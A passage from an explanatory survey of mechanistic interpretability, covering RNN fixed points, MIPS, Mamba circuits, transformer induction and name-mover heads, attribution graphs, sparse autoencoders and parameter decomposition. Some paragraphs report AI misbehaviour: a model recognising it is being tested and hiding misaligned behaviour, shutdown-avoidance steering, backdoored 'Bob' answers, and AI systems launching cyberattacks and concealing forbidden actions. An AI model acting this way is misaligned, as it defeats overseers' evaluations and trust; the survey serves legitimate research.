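$$q(x)=\tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2$$

where $F(x)$ is the rate at which state $x$ changes. A fixed point has $q=0$. They also keep slow points, where $q$ is merely small, because a network that moves slowly enough can use such a point as a memory for as long as the task requires. Their networks run in continuous time, where a direction that holds information has an eigenvalue near 0 instead of 1, but the method works in the same way for networks with discrete steps.

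Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to remember three bits. Each bit had its own input, and occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on that input set the bit's value. They found 26 fixed points, eight of which were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles that attract the network's state from every direction except one and push it away along that one.

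They tested the saddles' role by gradually strengthening a pulse meant to flip one bit. After a weak pulse, the state moved towards a saddle but then fell back to the old memory. Stronger pulses moved the state closer to the saddle, until one pushed it past and it settled into the new memory. Two other fixed points, each with four unstable directions, had no obvious use.

A second network, with 100 neurons, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be of any size. Storing two continuous values requires a two-dimensional set of memories, and the researchers found a nearly flat sheet of slow points. At each point on the sheet, the state hardly moved in two directions and returned quickly to the sheet in the other 98. They then replaced the network with linear systems, using the one for the nearest slow point at each moment. This reproduced the storage of the newest value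 well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was considerably less accurate at moving the previous value into its new place, where the error was 0.074.

Later researchers found similar structures in networks that read text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Their slow points lie roughly along a line, and a network stores its current estimate of the sentiment as a position on that line. As *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises, the corresponding shape for $N$ categories has $N-1$ dimensions, so three categories would give a triangle.

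A running total can't explain how a network handles "not good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line of slow points, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. Other directions, in which the state decays, accounted for the temporary effects of "extremely" and "not". While "not" is in effect, "good" pushes the verdict toward negative, with the same weights. A single linear approximation can't reproduce this, because in a linear system a word's effect doesn't depend on the words before it, so an explanation needs several approximations, made at different states.

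Fixed-point analysis works best when a network spends most of its time near slow points and uses few directions there. Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with problems that need more dimensions. The method also describes a network better between inputs than during them. In the AlgZoo network that tracks a running maximum, it would find where the maximum is stored but not the comparison that updates it.

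### Turning a network into Python code

After finding the fixed points, a person still has to work out what algorithm they implement. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated this step for simple tasks with MIPS, a system that trains a recurrent network and converts it into a Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's outputs. If the update is linear, with recurrent matrix $W$, changing the hidden state's coordinates to $h'=Ah$ replaces $W$ with $AWA^{-1}$. A good choice of $A$ makes most entries of the new matrix zero. This generalizes the rescaling that made the ten-parameter network readable.

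Next, MIPS looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. Suppose a neuron only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. These equal $1.5k+0.2$ for $k=1,2,4,5$, so the neuron can be treated as storing the integer $k$. With several neurons, the values form a grid of points in a higher-dimensional space. The network can then be written as a table from integers to integers, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that fits the table.

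For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. One was the output digit and the other the carry. If $c$ and $d$ are the next two digits and $b$ is the carry, the program it wrote computes

$$\text{output}=b\oplus c\oplus d,\qquad \text{new carry}=1\ \text{if}\ b+c+d>1,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the way people add on paper. Michaud and colleagues also proved with a verification tool that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof is about the program, so it applies to the network only where the two agree.

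MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It succeeded on sums of the last few numbers and on several simple physics simulations, but failed on the running maximum and minimum. It found a program for addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Noise or nonlinearity sometimes puts a few wrong integers in the table, so no simple formula fits the table. Other networks use a continuous quantity, as in tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far.

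Decoding many bits is also difficult, because a cluster's position doesn't necessarily show which bits it represents. MIPS tries every assignment, of which there are $4!=24$ for two bits, $8!=40{,}320$ for three and about $2\times10^{13}$ for four.

The test in which MIPS had its 32 successes was also favourable in another way. Michaud and colleagues discarded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and MIPS searched for the smallest network that could do each remaining task. It hasn't been tested on a large network that someone else trained for another purpose, or on one that makes mistakes.

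### Mamba and RWKV

Recurrent language models have returned in a different form. Mamba, which appeared in 2023, and RWKV perform about as well as transformers of the same size, and they need only a fixed amount of memory however long the text is. Mamba belongs to a family called state space models. Each of its layers runs many small recurrences in parallel, and each one updates a state $h_t$ from a single number $x_t$:

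$$h_t=a_t\odot h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t\cdot h_t+d\,x_t,\qquad a_t=e^{-\Delta_t\alpha}$$

The symbol $\odot$ again means multiplication entry by entry. The entries of $\alpha$ are positive and fixed after training, while $\Delta_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ depend on the layer's current input.

Each entry of the state thus has its own multiplier between 0 and 1. These multipliers are the eigenvalues, which one has to search for in older networks. If the input stays constant, each recurrence has exactly one fixed point, which is stable. The recurrence therefore can't store a bit as the $\tanh$ neuron does, and fixed-point analysis shows little about it.

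The multipliers change from token to token, so a layer can preserve its stored state at one token and overwrite it at the next. When an entry of $\alpha$ is 1, $\Delta_t=0.01$ gives a multiplier of 0.99 and $\Delta_t=0.1$ gives about 0.9. A larger $\Delta_t$ also increases $b_t$, so the layer writes more of the new input as it erases more of the old state.

Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream, as transformers do, so methods that only read from or write to this stream should work on all three. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested three such methods in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

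The first was steering. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour, such as a desire to avoid being shut down, and answers that don't. They added a multiple of this average to the activations while the model ran. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had little or no effect on flattery and refusals in either model.

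Changing a recurrent model's state can also steer it. Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's state once, just before it replied, using the difference between instructions to write in French and in English. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. Steering both the activations and the state had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

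The second method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's early layers mostly returned the input tokens instead of a prediction, because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and back.

The third test was whether a model's activations contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to pick out true answers on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, averaged over eleven tasks. Scores varied widely between tasks. On Mamba,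 the same probe scored 0.98 on one task and about 0.5 on two kinds of arithmetic.

These results show that much transfers, but none of the three methods gives a functional explanation. A probe can find the right answer in a layer without showing how the model computed it or whether later layers use it. Paulo and colleagues note that they did not test methods for finding circuits.

### A circuit for finding the right name

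Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a circuit in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used indirect object identification, a task that researchers had already studied in transformers. A typical prompt mentions Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then begins a sentence in which Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", and it chose the right name about 96% of the time.

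The researchers began with activation patching, swapping in activations from prompts with one name changed. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. To find out which layers move information between words, they blocked this movement in every layer and then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. They always had to restore layers 39 and 15, but layer 0 was unnecessary in 82% of cases. Layer 0's large effect in the patching experiment apparently comes from what it does at each word separately.

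Within layer 39, information about a name enters the recurrent state one token late. A small convolution over neighbouring tokens comes before the recurrence, and patching its parts separately showed that it shifts each name forward by one position, for unknown reasons. The convolution is designed to reach three tokens back, but the weights for the third were always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. An explanation based only on the published design would have missed the zero weights.

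The strongest evidence comes from editing names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the recurrence's input over 50 to 100 prompts for each name and position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's preferred answer accordingly more than 95% of the time. This suggests that layer 39 receives names as directions that one can add and subtract.

The averages for the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time. The convolution in layer 39 can't reach far enough back to recognise a repeated name, so an earlier layer must have marked it. The circuit is only a partial explanation, because it is still unknown how the earlier layer does this and how the layers after 39 turn the result into a word.

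The role of layer 39 clearly changes as the network reads the prompt. It takes in names at several points, carries them forward, and writes useful information to the residual stream only at the last token. Removing its outgoing connections at all positions except the last lowered a reduced circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

A single importance score for the layer would hide this, so the researchers modified an automatic circuit-finding method. The method normally adds up each connection's score over all positions, but their version keeps a separate score for each position. The resulting circuit is larger and specific to one sentence pattern. In some experiments, they could use only the three templates in which the names appeared at the same positions.

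Recent work suggests that results for one recurrent language model may not apply to another. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2026) examines how transformers, state space models and hybrids, which combine both kinds of layer, learn a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers had already found function vectors in transformers. These are activations that represent a task, such as giving a country's capital. Wang and colleagues found function vectors mainly in the attention layers and the Mamba layers. The vectors were more important when a task required facts stored in the model's weights than when the answer was in the prompt.

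But Mamba2, Mamba's successor, seemed to learn from examples in some other way. Wang and colleagues only speculate about this, and finding no function vectors wouldn't show what Mamba2 uses instead. They also found that models with similar scores on a task could differ internally, so similar scores are a poor reason to expect the same circuit.

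## How far does circuit analysis extend in transformers?

Most circuit research has been on transformers, partly because their residual stream makes it easier. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, whereas older recurrent networks overwrite their state at every step.

### A sum of paths

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used this property to rewrite very small transformers in a readable form. The models had at most two layers, with attention heads but no MLPs. For simplicity, the paper also ignored biases and the rescaling between layers.

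Let $t_i$ be a list with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The matrix $W_E$ turns this list into a vector, and $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. With one layer of attention, the scores at position $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i=W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which bypasses attention. It depends only on the current token, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but nothing about the rest of the text. Each head $h$ then adds a term for every position $j$ up to the current one. The number $A^h_{ij}$ is the percentage of its attention that the head gives to position $j$:

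$$A^h_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(t_i^\top W_E^\top W^h_{QK}W_E\,t_j\big)$$

Two matrices fully describe an attention head. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. Softmax turns the query-key match scores into percentages. If these percentages stay fixed, the logits are a weighted sum of the input tokens.

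Elhage and colleagues used this form to explain a kind of mistake. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and what it copies from "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word it attends from.

The formula describes these simplified models exactly, but they are still hard to grasp. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded copying matrix of a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their position to that of someone who understands how a giant linear regression works but can't keep all its weights in mind. They summarised the matrices by their eigenvalues and found that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied, raising the scores of the tokens they attended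 to or of similar ones.

### Induction heads

With a second layer, heads in that layer can use the output of heads in the first. The best-known result is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If the text contains A B … A, an induction head predicts B.

One example is a text that mentions "Lake Garda" and later reaches "Lake" again, where each word is one token. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Garda" attends to the position before it and writes into the residual stream at "Garda" that the previous word was "Lake". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Lake" attends to "Garda" because the word before it was "Lake". The head then copies "Garda", which raises its score as the next word.

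A one-layer model can't do this, because when its heads choose where to look, the vector at "Garda" contains nothing about the word before it. In the two-layer model, expanding the induction head's query-key match gives several terms, including

$$t_i^\top W_E^\top\,W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\,W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\,W_E\,t_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the one before position $j$. If the middle matrix gives high values when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The explanation also applies to sequences that never appeared in training, including random ones, because it depends only on whether two tokens match.

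Path expansion becomes unmanageable in larger models. With attention percentages fixed, a one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 paths from a token to the output, and a model with two such layers has 169. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 23 trillion paths before counting its MLPs. Researchers have therefore looked for the few paths that matter for a particular behaviour.

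### Naming the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, a task later used to study Mamba. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next word should be "Mary". The model assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

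The circuit has 26 attention heads, which together carry out three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first and record that this name is a repeat.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads read that record and change the queries of later heads, so that these look less at "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", look at the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

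Induction heads contribute to the first step by detecting that "John" has occurred before. The circuit uses this as a sign of repetition instead of a prediction of the next word, so knowing what a head does in one task may not be enough to explain its role in another.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network, so it mixes the head's direct effect with effects that pass through other heads. Path patching changes the output only along chosen routes, such as the one from a head straight to the logits. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names.

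Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers had the largest positive direct effect. On average, 59% of their attention was on the correct name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's output-value matrix to the vectors for many names. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of any name they attended to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong.

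Some heads began to copy the name only after the researchers removed the regular name movers. These backup heads make ablation unreliable, because removing an important head can have little effect if another takes over.

The circuit also leaves a good deal out. The researchers didn't analyse the MLPs. The model could usually still do the task when they removed any one MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of the later ones together. Their main measure was the difference between the two names' scores. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so much of its prediction concerns whether to say a name at all, which this measure doesn't capture. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit fails the hardest of their tests for missing parts.

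### Automating the search

This analysis took a lot of manual work on one type of sentence. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes a standard workflow that researchers have since partly automated. They first choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it and decide how to measure it. They then represent the model as a graph of components and connections, and remove the connections the behaviour doesn't need. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections when each head and MLP is counted as a component.

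ACDC, a 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues, automates the last step by removing connections one at a time as long as the model's behaviour hardly changes. Faster methods estimate the importance of every connection in a few passes through the model and keep the connections that score highest. All of these methods must be rerun from scratch for each new behaviour.

Khadka instead trained a reinforcement-learning agent to do the removing. It learned on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, which were variations on three tasks, and Khadka then tried it on seven others without further training. The score for a circuit is

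$$f=1-\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the same quantity with every connection cut. A perfect match therefore scores 1. For choosing a pronoun to match a name, the agent found a circuit of 628 connections that scored 0.997. For a simple syllogism, it kept 1,175 connections and scored only 0.826. A short round of further training cut the second circuit to 290 connections and raised its score to 0.920. The agent still does worse than a separate search for each behaviour on both circuit size and cost.

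For the six test behaviours with published circuits, the agent's circuits included 42 of the 44 components identified in earlier studies. This is a fairly lenient test, since several hundred connections can easily involve most of the model's 144 heads. In a stricter check, random sets of the same number of connections failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Khadka automated only the search, so someone still has to work out what each part computes before a list of 628 connections becomes a functional explanation. Someone also has to choose the behaviour beforehand, so the method can't discover behaviours nobody thought to look for.

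Interpretation also seems to be the part of circuit analysis that gets harder in larger models. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) summarises the evidence as mixed. The standard techniques still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. This is plausible because patching works the same way whatever a component represents, while explaining a component requires someone to recognise what it represents. Name movers are unusually easy to interpret because they work with whole words.

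### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLPs are also coarse units, since a single one can take part in many unrelated computations. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has to carry information from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions to just as many in later layers. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be especially hard to interpret.

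Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with learned features, each active on only a few inputs. They trained these features to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, using up to 10 million for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the largest set of features in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To avoid trivial cases, the researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

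To study one prompt, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention percentages at the values the model used. The output then matches the original exactly, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the routes from it to feature $t$. An attribution graph shows each term as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the less influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and researchers group similar features by hand.

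In one example, the 18-layer model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for producing the letters D, A and G in the right places. These lead to features for producing "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

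Attribution graphs leave out this influence because they fix the attention percentages. They can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why it attended to the source word. For the induction head, the graph would show that it copied "Garda" but not how it found "Garda", which is the most interesting part of the explanation.

An exact match on one prompt also doesn't prove that the features work the way the original MLPs do. The researchers tested this by changing features in the original model, and the effects generally agreed with the graph in direction, with some deviations. Their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is impressive for a commercial model, but each graph covers one token on one prompt, so even a successful graph explains much less than the account of modular addition does.

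### Do circuits recur in other models?

Circuit analysis would be far less work if researchers could reuse an explanation of one model for others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested whether they can, using previous-token heads, the first half of an induction circuit. The test covered Pythia language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

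Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token at 16 points in training. In all four model sizes, heads that specialised in attending to that token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their strongest heads over time. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads gave more attention to the preceding token.

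The location of these heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in the third layer in some versions and the fourth in others, and there was little agreement between model sizes. A researcher could reasonably expect to find a previous-token head in a new Pythia model, but would have to search for it. This is close to the easiest possible case, because the behaviour is simple and the models are closely related. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to, not how the models use the result, so similar heads could still have different roles.

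Venkatesh asked whether the design of attention affects circuits more than a model's size does. In standard attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, which most leading models now use or approximate to save memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with standard attention to three Qwen2.5 models with grouped-query attention. The largest model in each family had about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the number of ablations needed to destroy 80% of the models' performance.

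| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | 22 to 28 | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts known to all models in the family | 50 to 135 | 1 |

The second row omits the smallest Pythia model, which couldn't do the task. Within each family, the number of ablations didn't rise steadily with model size on every task, so size alone is a poor guide to how many heads a behaviour needs.

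The case for grouped attention as the cause is weaker. Venkatesh acknowledges that the model families also differ in their training data and methods, and their prompts for the fact-recall task were worded differently. The numbers of ablations aren't quite comparable either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 query heads share two sets of values, so removing one set disables half the heads in a layer, while an ablation in Pythia-1.4B disables one head in 16. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh gives the number of ablations needed on fact recall as one in some places and eight in another. The claim that fact recall suddenly becomes more concentrated in larger models depends partly on that number.

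In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both names and facts. Everything the model does later depends on that layer, so removing half of it might damage almost any task. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no such harm, but removing one in the first layer could still cause general damage. A test on unrelated text would help settle this. Even if the result holds, it identifies where the model is fragile, and a researcher would still have to explain what the head computes.

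### Why two large teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from complete reverse-engineering in December 2025. Smith and seven colleagues explained that they were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own, and listed several obstacles. Learned features still reproduce a model's activations with significant errors, which show no sign of disappearing. Models compensate for ablations, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Important behaviours now involve long chains of reasoning and tool use, which are much more complicated than choosing one word. Neel Nanda, one of the eight, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to the interviewer Wiblin.

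The team now measures its progress on safety-related test tasks. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, where the rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Despite a very incomplete understanding of the model, researchers raised the rate to about 8% by subtracting a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested. They found the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

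Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand how models work. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

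The newer tools often provide different information from a circuit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Like a probe, such a description shows what information is present but not how the model computed it.

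Smith and colleagues consider full reverse-engineering one bet among several, to be judged like any other method by its results on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives is whatever improves the metric, whether or not it adds to understanding. The post adds that a model's descriptions of activations can be fabricated. Other critics point out that major scientific discoveries seldom begin with a plan for their use. But a great deal of progress also comes from solving practical problems one at a time.

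A better argument for continuing is that practical methods work best when someone already knows what to look for. The researchers could subtract the model's awareness of being tested because they suspected it and could write prompts that brought it out. A complete explanation would also cover behaviour nobody had thought to test, which is why ARC wants to deduce a network's behaviour from its weights. Circuit analysis is still far from providing such an explanation for a large transformer, since it usually starts from a behaviour someone has already chosen.

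## Should the parts of an explanation be neurons, learned features or weight components?

The circuit for naming the indirect object consists of attention heads, and an attribution graph consists mostly of learned features. Researchers had to choose these parts before tracing how they work together. Heads and whole MLP layers are too coarse for most purposes, so researchers use three finer units. Neurons already exist in the network. Learned features belong to a second network, which researchers train on the first one's activations. Weight components are simple matrices that add up to a weight matrix.

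Neurons were the obvious choice, but most researchers gave up on them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls that the median neuron in that paper's small one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for readability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. By late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Goodfire were arguing for neurons again.

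### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used on InceptionV1, approximates a layer's activations as a constant $b$ plus a sum of a few features, $\sum_i f_i\,d_i$. It computes each feature's strength $f_i$ from the activations' component along one direction, $e_i$, and multiplies it by another direction, $d_i$, of length 1. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, $\lambda\sum_i f_i$.

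The penalty affects which features the autoencoder finds and lowers the strengths it assigns them. Take a layer of two neurons that represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, and the autoencoder assigns it strength $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is smallest at $f=1-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=0.2$ the assigned strength is 0.9.

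Suppose two of the features often appear together, both at strength 1, and their directions add to a vector also of length 1. Writing this vector as two features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, but an extra feature for the pair would incur only $\lambda$. If the pair is common enough, training will tend to create the extra feature, whether or not any later layer treats the pair as a unit.

A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to imitate a computation. It reads its features from an MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output, by minimising

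$$\Big\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Each learned feature is then a simple rule that adds $d_i$ to the output when the input contains $e_i$. Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs from a version in which a feature can contribute to several later layers.

Attention needs a different design, because it moves information between tokens. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) describes a pair of transcoders for each layer of GPT-2, one for the queries and one for the keys. The match between position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ becomes

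$$\text{match}(t,s)\approx\tfrac18\Big(b^Q+\sum_i f^Q_{t,i}\,u^Q_i\Big)\cdot\Big(b^K+\sum_j f^K_{s,j}\,u^K_j\Big)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. The terms show why a head attends to a word, an explanation that ordinary attribution graphs leave out. With 10 to 20 active features on each side, one head has 100 to 400 such terms for each pair of positions.

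All these methods assume that a network represents features linearly. This means that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction, and two features together are the sum of their vectors. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats this assumption as more fundamental than the assumption that each feature has a single dimension. It argues that most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that new methods would be needed if representations aren't linear.

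*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, adding more of a direction should only strengthen the same behaviour. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that produce two different tasks separately but an unrelated third task when added together. However, Hewitt trained the directions to have these effects, so the results show how a network can respond to unusual activations and are weaker evidence about the activations that ordinary text produces.

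### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sum of learned features never quite equals the original activations, and the usual score can make the error look negligible. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and rises to 10 when researchers delete a layer's activations. If they replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction instead and the loss is 2.2, the autoencoder has recovered 97.5% of the lost performance. But two models whose losses differ by 0.2 can have had very different amounts of training.

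Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this comparison for the best autoencoders of the time. Inserting one at a single layer usually made a language model predict text about as poorly as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. A circuit needs autoencoders at several layers, which could worsen the predictions further. Nanda agreed with the general point but warned that the right conversion from loss to computation is hard to find.

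Attribution graphs add back, as an error term, the part of the network's activations that the learned features miss. This term is a vector that nobody has interpreted, so if it contributes much to an answer, the features explain only the rest.

A readable feature is also weak evidence that the network learned something. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a word or topic even if the network does nothing useful with it.

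Researchers have used learned features to study large commercial models. According to a summary in the LessWrong post *i am the golden gate bridge*, Anthropic used them to find how Claude Sonnet represents millions of concepts. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic hasn't published either model's size.

Even a perfect transcoder could describe the wrong computation. For positive inputs, the three-unit network that returns the larger of two numbers has the same output as

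$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\big]$$

A transcoder could learn this formula with no reconstruction error, even though the network never computes $x_1+x_2$. Bushnaq and colleagues make a related objection in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A transcoder replaces the network's functions with simpler ones of a different form, so its features don't show which weights perform the computation. This makes it hard to edit the weights precisely or to predict what the network will do on a different kind of text.

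### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx\approx\sum_c (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

Each weight component measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in the input and outputs that amount along $u_c$. The method can use more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can find computations on features in superposition.

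A matrix has endlessly many decompositions of this kind. For example, the matrix that copies two inputs unchanged is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If only one of the two inputs is ever nonzero at a time, the first decomposition needs one component at a time, while the second needs both. If the inputs are always equal or always opposite, the second needs fewer components. The weights are the same in both cases, so which decomposition is better depends on the data.

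*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) sets out three requirements for a good decomposition. Faithfulness means the components add up to the original weights. Minimality means the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and simplicity means each component involves as few matrices and independent directions as possible. An earlier method from 2025 pursued the same aims, but each of its components was as large as the entire network, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory as the network. Users also had to guess in advance how many components the network needed on each input. Single-matrix components of the form $u_cv_c^\top$ take much less memory and are simple by construction.

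To achieve minimality, the 2025 method estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of each component on each input, from 0 to 1. A tiny extra network makes the estimate from $v_c\cdot x$. The method then multiplies the component by

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

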